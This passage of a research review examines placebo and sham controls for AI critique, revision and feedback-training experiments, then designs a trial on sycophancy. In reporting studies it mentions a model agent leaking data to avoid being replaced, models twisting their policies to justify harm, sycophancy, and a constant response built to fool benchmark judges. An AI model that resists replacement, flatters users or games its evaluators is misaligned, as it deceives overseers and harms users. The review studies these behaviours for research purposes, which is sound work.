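The real facts were up to six tests that the program had failed, written out as inputs and outputs. The placebo had the same number of bullet points, but they were general statements about requirements, with no function names or test values. The prompts in both arms included the same failed program and averaged 1,483 and 1,476 characters. The two sets of bullets still differed in wording and in how many numbers they contained.

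The models solved 15 more cases with the real facts than with the placebo. İşcan tested this difference with an exact paired test, which uses only the cases solved in one condition but not the other. There were 29 of these, and 22 were solved with the real facts. If the content made no difference, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and 22 or more heads in 29 tosses come up about 0.4% of the time. So the content of the feedback mattered for these cases and models.

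The critique's content did not help enough to beat fresh sampling, which also solved 26 cases without any feedback. Because every case began with no successes, the content share of the 26 is 15/26, or 58%, against the placebo and zero against fresh sampling. The comparison with the placebo shows that the model used the facts, but a developer would have gained nothing by supplying them instead of sampling again.

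The other arms help explain the tie. When told to correct its solution without being shown it, the model solved three fewer cases than with fresh sampling, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the failed program to the prompt lowered the count by another 15, and adding the test facts to that raised it by 18. The facts therefore mostly offset the harm from the failed program. İşcan could not tell whether the code itself or the extra length caused that harm, since adding the program nearly tripled the prompt from 478 to 1,290 characters.

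The two procedures solved the same number of cases but may not be interchangeable, because they solved mostly different ones. Only six cases were solved by both, and each procedure solved 20 that the other missed. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points, which is wide when each rate is only 9%. The budgets were also equal only in the number of programs written. Prompts with the program and facts were more than three times as long as those for fresh sampling, so a budget that also counted prompt length would have allowed fresh sampling some extra attempts.

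The advantage of facts over placebo is less certain than the main result suggests. It reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases, where the facts won one disagreement and the placebo won three. Four disagreements are weak evidence, since four tosses of a fair coin would give one head or none 31% of the time. But if the facts' true win rate were three-quarters, as it was in the main sample, a result this poor would occur only about 5% of the time.

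İşcan later ran 69 cases in which the model's best earlier program had already passed at least a third of the public tests. With the facts, the model solved only one more case than with the placebo, the program with meaningless bullets (*p* = 0.50). It solved six more with the facts than with fresh sampling (*p* = 0.073), so the placebo led to five more solutions than fresh sampling. A program that is nearly right may be worth showing to the model whatever feedback comes with it. A replication with larger models and new problems would be more informative than a finer analysis of these counts.

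### The failed attempt as a bad example

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied why a model might do worse after seeing its own mistake, using models that call software tools, for example to look up a contact or create a calendar event. When a call fails, the surrounding program normally copies the call and the error message into the transcript and asks the model to continue. Gumaan measured how likely six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to write the same call again.

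Recording the failure made repetition more likely in all six. The average probability of the failed call, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. To test whether the models had misread the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement that mentioned neither success nor failure. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the increase. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, and the error message did not overcome this tendency.

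Adding a corrective hint that named the right argument did not measurably change the chance that the model repeated the failed call. Removing the failed call reduced repetition, and what replaced it made little difference. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well as a description of what had gone wrong. The diagnosis therefore added nothing to the placebo for this narrow outcome, although a model may still need a diagnosis to find the right call.

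Gumaan then let one model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks.

| Treatment of failed calls | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error message copied in | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Description of the failure in place of the call | 16% | 33% |
| Call and error copied in, exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |
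| Failed attempt deleted | 80% | 33% |

Only the instruction raised the number of tasks solved, from 10 to 14. Its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Blocking repeats cut repetition sharply but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. Repeating a failed call wastes a step, but avoiding the repeat doesn't give the model a better next step.

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, which seems to contradict İşcan, whose models did well when they started afresh. The results differ because Gumaan's model always chose the most likely next token, so the same prompt led to the same call and the same failure. İşcan's models sampled with some randomness, so a fresh start could produce a different program. "Try again without feedback" is therefore a strong baseline only when the attempts can differ.

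### Replacing the draft

A poor attempt can also mislead bigger models. Ning and colleagues had one model draft an answer and another review it, then replaced the draft with one with no useful content. The replacement was a function with no working code for programming problems, and two meaningless reasons plus an answer letter chosen without regard to the question for multiple-choice questions. In a further arm, the reviewer answered the question without a draft.

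The table gives the percentage correct for GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Gemini Flash, each reviewing the other.

| Test and reviewer | Draft as written | Reviewer answering directly | Reviewer with empty draft | Reviewer with real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Gemini Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| Science questions, GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 57.6 |
| Programming, Gemini Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
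| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 51.6 |

On science questions, having a stronger model review a weaker model's draft raised the score from 33.3% to 87.4%. The stronger model did about as well without seeing the draft, so little of the gain came from correcting it. On programming problems, seeing the real draft lowered the score by 7.9 points compared with seeing an empty one. With a second pair of models, the loss was 3.1 points, rising from 0.6 on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewer tries to repair the weak program's structure when it would do better to write its own.

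Drafts from the stronger model, Gemini Flash, raised the weaker reviewer GPT-4o-mini's scores by about 25 points on both the science and programming tests. On science, however, GPT-4o-mini's reviews changed many correct answers to wrong ones, reducing Gemini Flash's score from 89.9% to 57.6%, so submitting the drafts unchanged would have been better. On programming, the reviews improved on the drafts by 8 points.

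In the table, Gemini Flash solved 43.1% of the programming problems directly and 86.0% when it reviewed an empty function. Ning and colleagues attribute this gain to the structure that the empty function provides, but the review prompt also told the model to look carefully for errors, while the direct prompt asked only for the solution. No arm used the review prompt without a draft, so the cause of the 43-point gain is unclear. The comparison between real and empty drafts avoids this problem because both arms used the same review prompt.

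The placebo for science questions wasn't entirely inert either, because it suggested a random answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.5 points lower with it than when answering directly. The difference could be chance, but if the random answer did mislead the model, the real draft's 26.8-point advantage over the empty one is slightly too large. The shuffled critique gave a higher content share in the writing experiment for the same reason.

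### Accurate feedback that may not help

Facts from outside a model do not always help it. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen models to write test inputs that would expose faulty programs. After each round, the model received feedback that showed which inputs had caught which programs. In the placebo arm, the feedback reported similar amounts of progress but scrambled the links between inputs and programs.

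On 114 problems, scrambled feedback had nearly the same effects as real feedback. Compared with independent sampling, real feedback lowered the share of faulty programs caught by 6.1 percentage points for the older model and raised it by 2.7 for the newer one, while scrambled feedback lowered it by 6.2 and raised it by 3.2. Without the placebo, these results could have been mistaken for evidence that only the newer model could use feedback. The longer, multi-round format apparently caused these changes, perhaps along with the general signal of progress that both feedback arms received. The older model also lost more of its test inputs to formatting errors.

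Liang and colleagues designed that placebo after seeing the results for real feedback, so they ran all the arms again on 138 new problems. Real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for the older model (95% interval 0.1 to 3.9) and by 0.3 points for the newer one (−1.4 to 2.0). They had decided in advance to call the arms equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 2 points of zero, and to call real feedback superior only if it lay entirely above 2. Neither result met either condition. When they equalized the number of usable test inputs in the two arms, the advantage of real feedback for the older model disappeared.

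The effect of accurate links is therefore unresolved, and it could still be real but small. It would plausibly be small because the model saw only code names for the faulty programs, never the programs themselves or their output. It is hard to know what to try next after learning that the third input caught program F12, but not what is wrong with F12. İşcan's facts were easier to use because they gave the inputs and outputs of the failed tests.

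### Pressure to revise

A loop can also supply criticism that is specific, well written and wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested what happens when a model revises its answers on the advice of a "blind" judge. "Blind" here means that the judge lacks the source material or instructions the answer had to follow, not that it is unaware of which answer was revised.

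A blind judge might object that an answer is entirely in capital letters when the user had asked for capitals. The model then corrects the supposed fault and breaks the instruction. In the test of instruction following, the first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using the blind judge's reports, they met 70%, and each further round made them worse. They met 87% when the model was told only to revise, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of the requirements it had missed.

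Half of the six-point gain from the accurate list therefore came from the request to revise, leaving a content share of 50%. With the blind judge's reports as the sham, the formula gives (90 − 70) / (90 − 84), or 333%. A share above 100% is a sign that the sham did harm. The blind judge's reports lowered the score by 14 points, more than twice the 6 points that the accurate list added. The scores are easier to interpret than any percentage calculated from them.

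The blind judge in this test was an extreme case because it had not seen the task at all. Kumar and colleagues also tried a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints, as can happen when a company keeps its rules in a separate prompt, and the damage was nearly as great. On question answering, where the judge saw the question but not the source knowledge, the answers also got worse. The loss on arithmetic was small enough to be due to chance. The three authors work for a company, Hosho, but selective reporting is less of a concern than usual because they recorded numerical predictions before running the experiments and reported that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the target.

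### When the content helps

A critique is most likely to help when it gives the model information it lacks and can use, such as test failures with their inputs and outputs, an accurate list of missed requirements, or a draft by a much stronger model. Human feedback also provided such information in the code-repair study by Olausson and colleagues. A self-critique without tools contains only what the model could have worked out from the prompt and the draft.

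A critique can help without outside information, though. The trained critic in the writing experiment was no larger than the writer and had no more information about the task, yet its critiques raised the score nearly two points above that of an ordinary second pass. A draft can usually be improved in dozens of ways, and the critic had learned to pick a change that mattered and that this writer could make. This is a real specific effect, but the critic was trained for a particular writer. An experiment with an untrained critic may find a much smaller effect without contradicting this result.

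The summaries and the writing tasks both suggest that larger models are better at acting on a critique. But larger models are also better at finding faults without one, which would explain why critiques stopped mattering for the larger models that Bai and colleagues tested. Self-critique might therefore help models of middling ability most. Most of the placebo-controlled experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they can't show how much it helps the best models of late 2026. The benefit of supplying test results or missing source material should depend less on model size, because a model cannot deduce a fact that appears nowhere in its input.

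How much harm a poor draft does depends on the task. In programming, one bad decision can ruin everything built on it, and starting again often takes less work than revising, whereas most of a notice with an omission is worth keeping. This may be why the content of critiques produced a clear net gain in writing but only tied with fresh sampling in programming. However, the writing experiment had no fresh-sampling arm, in which the model could have used the same three calls to write three independent drafts and a blinded judge could have chosen the best.

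## Controls for training on AI feedback

Bad feedback in training changes the model itself, so it can affect more than the single answer that a bad critique spoils. Training a model to favour answers that a judge scored highly can also make its answers longer, tidier or more confident, or bring out a skill it already had. Some of these changes could happen whatever the judge preferred. Suppose a judge prefers notices about the water supply that name the building and give the hours, and these notices are also longer. A model trained on thousands of these preferences may include more details because it has learned that they matter, or only because it has learned to write more.

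### What each control holds fixed

A control for training replaces the feedback, or one part of it, and leaves the rest of the procedure alone.

| Control | What replaces the real feedback | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | A coin toss for each answer | The questions, the training algorithm and the number of updates |
| Shuffled preferences | The real scores, dealt out at random among answers to the same question | All of the above, plus the spread of scores and the number of ties |
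| Length or format reward | A score for length, or for putting the answer in the right place | A consistent signal that the model can learn |
| Irrelevant principles | Judgments based on principles that have nothing to do with the outcome | The judge, including its general taste in writing |
| Reversed principles or labels | The opposite verdict | The amount of information in the labels |
| Imitation | The stronger model's own answers, which the student copies | Access to the stronger model |

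Shuffled preferences match real feedback more closely than random rewards do. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) points out that independent random scores do not reproduce the ties and spread of the real ones. Many algorithms learn only from differences between answers to the same question, so if real judges often give two answers the same score and a random number generator never does, the control provides more training signal than the treatment.

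An irrelevant principle is a weaker sham control. A judge asked which of two notices better respects the rules of chess may still pick the better-written one, and training on its choices could then improve the model's writing. This control therefore tests the principle's contribution but provides little evidence about the judge's.

### Random rewards that raised maths scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the best-known experiment with random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by reinforcement learning and varied what earned a reward between runs. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

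| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

With random rewards as the sham, the content share of the 29.1-point gain is (29.1 − 21.4) / 29.1, or 26%. Most of these rewards come from an answer key or a simple rule, so they are not AI feedback. The exception is the reward for the model's most common answer, where the model supplies its own training signal. That reward produced a gain of 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards did. Without the random-reward arm, this gain would have seemed to show that a model can teach itself mathematics.

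Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, including Llama3 and OLMo2. Whether they help may depend on how well the model suits the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the others tested.

Some of the gain on MATH-500 also came from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* first in their audit of understated baselines, discussed earlier. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause. The untrained Qwen model did much worse when questions arrived in a chat format it had never learned. Training with rewards largely brought it back to the level it had already reached without that format.

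### Why a coin toss might help

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. With random rewards, each answer's probability is as likely to rise as to fall, so the changes should cancel out.

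Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to "clipping", a limit on how far one update can move each token's probability, typically 20% of its old value. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, so clipping can't restrain its increase. Clipping does restrain less common tokens, and over many updates this asymmetry could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its solutions as computer code, without running the code, and this habit correlates with correct answers. It appeared in 65% of responses before training and in more than 90% afterwards, even with uninformative rewards.

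Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested that explanation by switching clipping off. Accuracy under random rewards often still rose without clipping, and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and they calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times larger than the correction due to clipping. These results are fairly strong evidence against clipping as the main cause.

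Wu and colleagues favoured contamination as the explanation, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problems from a newer set. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the network from reasoning to recall. But that analysis counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what is in dispute.

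Chen and colleagues argued that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because such rewards also raised a Llama model's score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the run became unstable and collapsed. This is a weak counterexample, since they say the model's base and teacher both showed contamination on the same test. Their better example is a smaller Qwen model that gained little even though it was probably contaminated too, so memorised answers are evidently not enough to produce a large gain.

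Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. If 12 answers in a group of 16 are correct, accurate rewards would push the correct answers up by a combined 3 units, and random rewards lose 3 of those units on average. If 8 are correct, the push would be 4 units and the average loss is also 4. Random rewards therefore lose the whole push on average in both cases. This may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

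Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two versions of the model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training and trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version improved more, so the effect depends partly on the model being trained. The test problems were newly generated, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

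The average gains in this experiment were much smaller than the best ones. Using answers written by the earlier version, the later one rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. The best run contributed 66.5 of the 72 points gained in total, and the other 15 averaged about 0.4 points each. When the later version used its own answers, the gains were more evenly spread and averaged 13.7 points. Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces information about the correct answers, much as a loop does when it stops at the right answer. A random-reward control therefore needs many runs, and the mean is the number to compare with the treatment.

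In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, up from 20.5%. When they removed the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Random rewards can apparently strengthen a way of working that the prompt triggers, even if there is no problem to solve.

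The debate is not settled. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and others in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the cause as an open question and notes that the gains largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. Contamination and the unfamiliar chat format probably explain much of Qwen's result on MATH-500, and the OLMo experiments suggest that random rewards can occasionally bring out a real skill. Under either explanation, the 21.4-point gain did not depend on which answers the rewards favoured. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends routinely running such arms as controls on several model families.

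### Rewarding length alone

A reward for length can help show whether a model has learned something real but trivial from its feedback, which random rewards can't do because they teach nothing consistent. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) studied training on human preferences, where a reward model learns to predict which answers people like. They grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards within each band before and after training. If answers of the same length score no better after training, a higher overall average comes just from writing longer answers.

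On one set of questions, WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained after this comparison. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the results were comparable to ordinary training. The 2% refers to the reward model's scores, so it doesn't show that people saw no other improvement. Longer answers may also have been better. Tests by Yin and colleagues showed that current judges resist padding much better, at least on school mathematics, so the 2% figure should not be applied to today's models. The control is still worth running because it takes only a few lines of code and any judge may have an equally simple preference.

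### Imitating the teacher

A common recipe for AI feedback in 2023 was to train a model to copy answers written by GPT-3.5, then improve it by reinforcement learning with GPT-4 as the judge. Any gain from the second step could therefore come from the feedback itself or from the introduction of a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated the two by training the student to copy GPT-4's answers from the start. This imitation alone did better than the existing pipelines that used feedback. They concluded that virtually all of the improvement from the reinforcement learning step was due to the weaker teacher in the first step.

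The experiment tested instruction-following in chat with models that are now old, and Sharma and colleagues found that the gains varied considerably with the base model, the judge and the test. Imitation can also serve as a control only when the feedback comes from a stronger model. Bai and colleagues used a model's judgments to train another model of the same kind, and a company training its best model has no stronger one to imitate.

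Newer work supports part of Sharma's finding. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) separately varied the quality of the chosen answers and the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. The quality of the chosen answers mattered more. We would expect this if much of the benefit comes from having good answers to copy, although somebody's judgment still determined which answers were chosen.

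A control from *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* would test this more directly. It pairs two different correct answers to the same question and labels one "preferred" at random. The student still sees two correct answers, but the label carries no information about which is better.

Some results are hard to interpret without a control arm trained on shuffled labels. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that labels from a model with 125 million parameters worked about as well as human labels, or better, for training models up to a hundred times larger. The size of the labelling model made little difference, and in some cases the small model beat GPT-4. Choosing between two answers may be easy enough for a small model, or the labels may hardly matter, in which case shuffled labels would have worked nearly as well.

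Labels carry information in at least some settings. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) shuffled human preferences among answers to the same question, ten times for each of four combinations of model and data. Training on the real preferences did more than training on any of the 40 shuffles to widen the margin by which the model favoured the answers people liked. If the preferences were meaningless, the real ones would come first in any one combination about one time in 11, and in all four about one time in 15,000 if the combinations are independent. But this margin is close to what the training aimed to increase, so the test shows that the models learned the preferences, not that they became more useful.

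Preference labels may carry information the developer did not intend. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), the judge was biased towards a particular animal. For two of the animals, models trained on its labels with DPO beat a control model in 80% and 96% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the labels, these figures fell to 2% and 4%. The bias was not always transmitted: for a third animal, the figures were 44% with the original labels and 28% with the swapped ones. A quirk transmitted this way would count as a specific effect in any comparison with shuffled preferences, because shuffling destroys it too.

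### One judge for training and testing

If the same AI judge supplies the training signal and scores the result, a higher score may show only that the trained model has learned to match the judge's biases. Suppose a judge adds five points to any answer with headings. If training on its scores raises the share of answers with headings by 40 percentage points, the average score rises by two points even if no reader finds the answers more useful. Controls that use random rewards or shuffled preferences don't reveal this problem, because they remove the judge's bias from the training but not from the test. The inflated gain therefore looks like a specific effect.

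The extreme case is a "null model", which gives the same answer to every question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes one whose fixed, irrelevant response had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judges answers against those of a reference model. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, both near the top. The researchers designed the text to fool the judge, without seeing the benchmark's questions, and an ordinary constant answer such as "I can help with that" would presumably do badly. But reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well, so a judge with this weakness is a risky source of both training rewards and evaluation scores.

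Using a different judge for the test helps only if it makes different mistakes. As mentioned earlier, *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. It covered three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the data: they were the same model, one inherited from the other, or both belonged to the same family. The bias was harder to detect than those earlier research had found in model judges.

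Judges from different developers can miss the same harmful responses. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) examined 30 harmful responses that a commercial safety judge had confidently passed. Two other safety classifiers confidently missed 15 and 16 of these, whereas each would have missed about three if the errors were independent. A developer who trained a model on feedback from one of these judges and tested it with another would therefore miss about half of such failures.

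### Changing the constitution

One way to test Constitutional AI is to keep the procedure and change the principles. *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (2025), on mental-health chatbots, compared models trained with vague principles, models trained with specific ones, an untrained model and a larger model. *C3AI* (2025) compared fine-tuning on 58 principles with fine-tuning on 15 selected from them. These comparisons can help in choosing a constitution, but neither included irrelevant principles, so they can't separate the effect of the principles' content from the effect of the training.

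Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, wrote two constitutions and used each as the control for the other. Both stated the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. For each constitution, they trained a separate copy of a Llama model on texts discussing it, then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. A generic effect of training can't easily explain this difference, because it would have pushed both copies the same way.

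Li and colleagues also measured what they call agentic misalignment, in which a model working as a company's email agent does something harmful, such as leaking data, to avoid being replaced. Training on texts about a document of principles, followed by fine-tuning on matching conversations, cut the rate from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The study had no control model trained on 41 million tokens of unrelated text, so part of the improvement could come from the extra training itself rather than from the content of the texts.

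Another, better-matched comparison used three documents containing the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and the third added sub-rules to match the length of the explanations. Both additions reduced misalignment. One model twisted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with the sub-rules, and 2% with the explanations. The explanations therefore did better than other added text of the same length, at least on this measure.

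Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, came closer to a dismantling study of revision. Their pipeline generated conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem. In the last step, Claude reviewed the conversation with the relevant part of its constitution in view and rewrote the response. Training on the finished conversations reduced misalignment from 22% in the original model to about 1%. Without the last step, the rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the rewrite. Leaving out an earlier rewrite of the user's question made almost no difference.

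The 18-point difference combines any effects of a second pass and of the constitution, because removing the step removed both. Having the model rewrite with an unrelated document in view would separate them. Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the content mattered. Training on conversations in which the model just avoided the harmful action reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%. When extra instructions led the model to explain its values as well, the rate fell to about 3%. Choosing conversations by their score from the company's preference model did worse than either.

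### Whether safety has been tested this way

Most training experiments with content-free feedback have measured mathematical performance or chat quality. A few from 2026 measured safety, but none repeated Constitutional AI's original two-stage method with irrelevant principles or shuffled AI preferences.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) came closest to using a sham constitution. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, mostly advice and stories, and as many based on a handbook of careful work that contained no values. They produced the two collections in nearly identical steps, and the collections were similar in length and variety. They then trained small add-ons for existing models on each collection and tested whether the models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

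Models trained on the sham document, a handbook about doing careful work, resisted fewer attacks and refused less often than untrained models. Models trained on the constitution resisted more attacks than untrained models, by about 15 percentage points when the attacks were spread over several messages. The content share is therefore above 100%, as it was when a blind judge's reports made answers worse. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so training on the constitution apparently had to make up for that loss before it showed any gain. The handbook may also have encouraged models to do whatever they were asked, in which case it was not a neutral sham.

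Lowet and Kurzeja used the control by subtracting the handbook add-on from the constitution add-on. This raised resistance to the longer attacks by about 30 points, twice as much as the constitution add-on alone did, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Claude models wrote the documents and marked most of the tests, and in one test Opus 5 did both. The control reduces the risk of a judge favouring Claude's style, because both collections of documents have that style, but a judge that shares the constitution's values could still favour the model trained on them.

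A shuffled control gave a different result. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used human moral judgments instead of AI feedback. Its method trains a model to form similar internal representations of actions that people judge alike. The control shuffled the judgments among the actions. The table shows how far the success rate of attacks fell on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

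| Model | Fall with real judgments (points) | Fall with shuffled judgments (points) | Shuffled as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.45 | 2.34 | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.15 | 4.36 | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.33 | 1.67 | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.00 | 1.33 | 67% |

The shares probably overstate the generic effect, because the researchers kept the version from each shuffled run that happened to match human judgments best, so the control still had some content. When they followed a shuffled run of the smallest model throughout training, they detected no change in attacks.

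Training the models on the same real judgments with DPO taught them to give the approved moral verdicts, but attacks on the smallest model succeeded 11.41 points more often. The DPO training had no shuffled control, so it isn't clear whether the judgments caused this increase or any DPO training would have.

Safety training on a judge's scores still lacks such a control. For their main result, Lee and colleagues trained a Llama model with the commercial safety judge and an added reward for helpfulness. The success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to 3.3% or less. All six of their reward conditions used real judgments. If training on random scores weakened the model's safeguards, as the handbook did, the drop from 28.7% would understate the judge's effect.

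## A trial design that separates the sources of gain

Kim and colleagues used sham critiques in their writing experiment, and Mirzaei used equal-compute sampling, but neither used both. One trial could combine these controls with a well-prompted baseline and a blinded judge. The trial described here tests whether critique and revision make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

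In most of the questions, the user holds a mistaken belief or has a poor plan and plainly hopes the model will endorse it. For example, the building manager writes that an hour's notice of the water cut is plenty, and asks the model to agree. In a third of the questions the user is right, so a model can't do well by disagreeing with everybody. Before the trial, the researchers write down what an acceptable answer to each question must do. An acceptable answer to the manager must say that an hour is too short for residents to prepare. A judge passes or fails each answer, and an arm's score is the percentage that pass. The same design would work for harmful answers if a third of the requests were harmless but sounded dangerous.

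### Six arms

| Arm | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Answers once, with a carefully written prompt. This answer is also the draft for the next four arms. |
| Revision without critique | Rewrites the draft after a request to improve it |
| Generic critique | Rewrites the draft after general advice that is the same for every draft |
| Shuffled critique | Rewrites the draft after a real critique of another draft |
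| Matched critique | Rewrites the draft after a critique of that draft |
| Equal-cost sampling | Writes several independent answers for the price of the matched-critique arm, and keeps one by a fixed rule |

The sampling arm needs a selection rule because a vote won't work on free-form answers. A simple rule is to have the same model choose the most honest answer, using a one-line prompt the researchers fix in advance. The judge that scores the trial must not make this choice, since that would give the sampling arm an unfair advantage.

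Each comparison between arms answers a different question:

| Question | Arms to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the whole procedure beat a good prompt? | Matched critique and single answer |
| Does a second pass help by itself? | Revision without critique and single answer |
| Is a critic worth adding to a revision loop? | Matched critique and revision without critique |
| Would general advice do as well? | Matched critique and generic critique |
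| Does it matter that the critique fits the draft? | Matched critique and shuffled critique |
| Is critique a good use of the computation? | Matched critique and equal-cost sampling |

A company choosing a procedure could leave out the two sham arms, but a researcher who claims that models learn from the content of critiques would need them. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of code repair, defines placebos to include feedback stripped of its relevant content and feedback assigned to the wrong task, so both shams qualify.

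Shuffling critiques works badly if most drafts have the same fault. "You agreed with the user to be polite" would fit many sycophantic drafts, so many shuffled critiques would be accurate by accident. Gumaan had this problem with a placebo that showed the model a different failed call from the one being scored. The two calls shared most of their text, so the placebo delivered part of the treatment. In the sycophancy trial, the researchers could take the shuffled critiques from drafts with other kinds of fault, such as a wrong date or a missing detail, and have someone count how many still apply.

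### What has to match

The four revision arms start from the same draft, word for word, and use the same model, sampling settings and instruction to revise. Every draft is revised, including those that would already pass, and every revision counts in the results, including those that make the answer worse.

Matching the effort that goes into the prompts is harder. If the critic's instructions warn against flattery, the prompt for the single answer should warn against it too. Otherwise the trial repeats the mistake in the test with 20 to 30 required words, where the model got a clear statement of the task only at the feedback stage.

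All arms should return only the finished answer, within the same word limit and with no apology or mention of an earlier version. The sham critiques should be about as long as the real ones and come with the same introduction.

The sampling arm has to use the same total number of tokens as the matched-critique arm. A critique and a revision may use fewer tokens than two more full answers, so the researchers can score samples of two, three and four answers and estimate the score at the matched-critique arm's exact token count, much as Mirzaei did with votes. Some methods keep an advantage under this kind of control. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) tested a system that writes and then revises reviews of research papers. A control that used nearly the same number of calls and output tokens, but only to generate criticism, had more than twice the system's rate of major overcriticism.

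Many models can be set to reason at length before they answer, and this setting should also be the same in every arm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A sycophancy trial could similarly show that critique helps with one setting but not the other, so it is worth running the trial both ways if users can change the setting.

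### An invented result

Suppose the trial has 900 questions and produces these invented scores:

| Arm | Score |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 60 |
| Revision without critique | 63 |
| Generic critique | 64 |
| Shuffled critique | 62 |
| Matched critique | 68 |
| Equal-cost sampling | 67 |
| Matched critique, with a judge who knows which answers are revisions | 71 |

A paper that included only the first and last rows would report a gain of 11 points. Three of those points come from the label, because the same answers score 68 when the judge doesn't know they are revisions. Another 3 come from the second pass and 5 from the critique, though general advice would have produced 1 of those 5.

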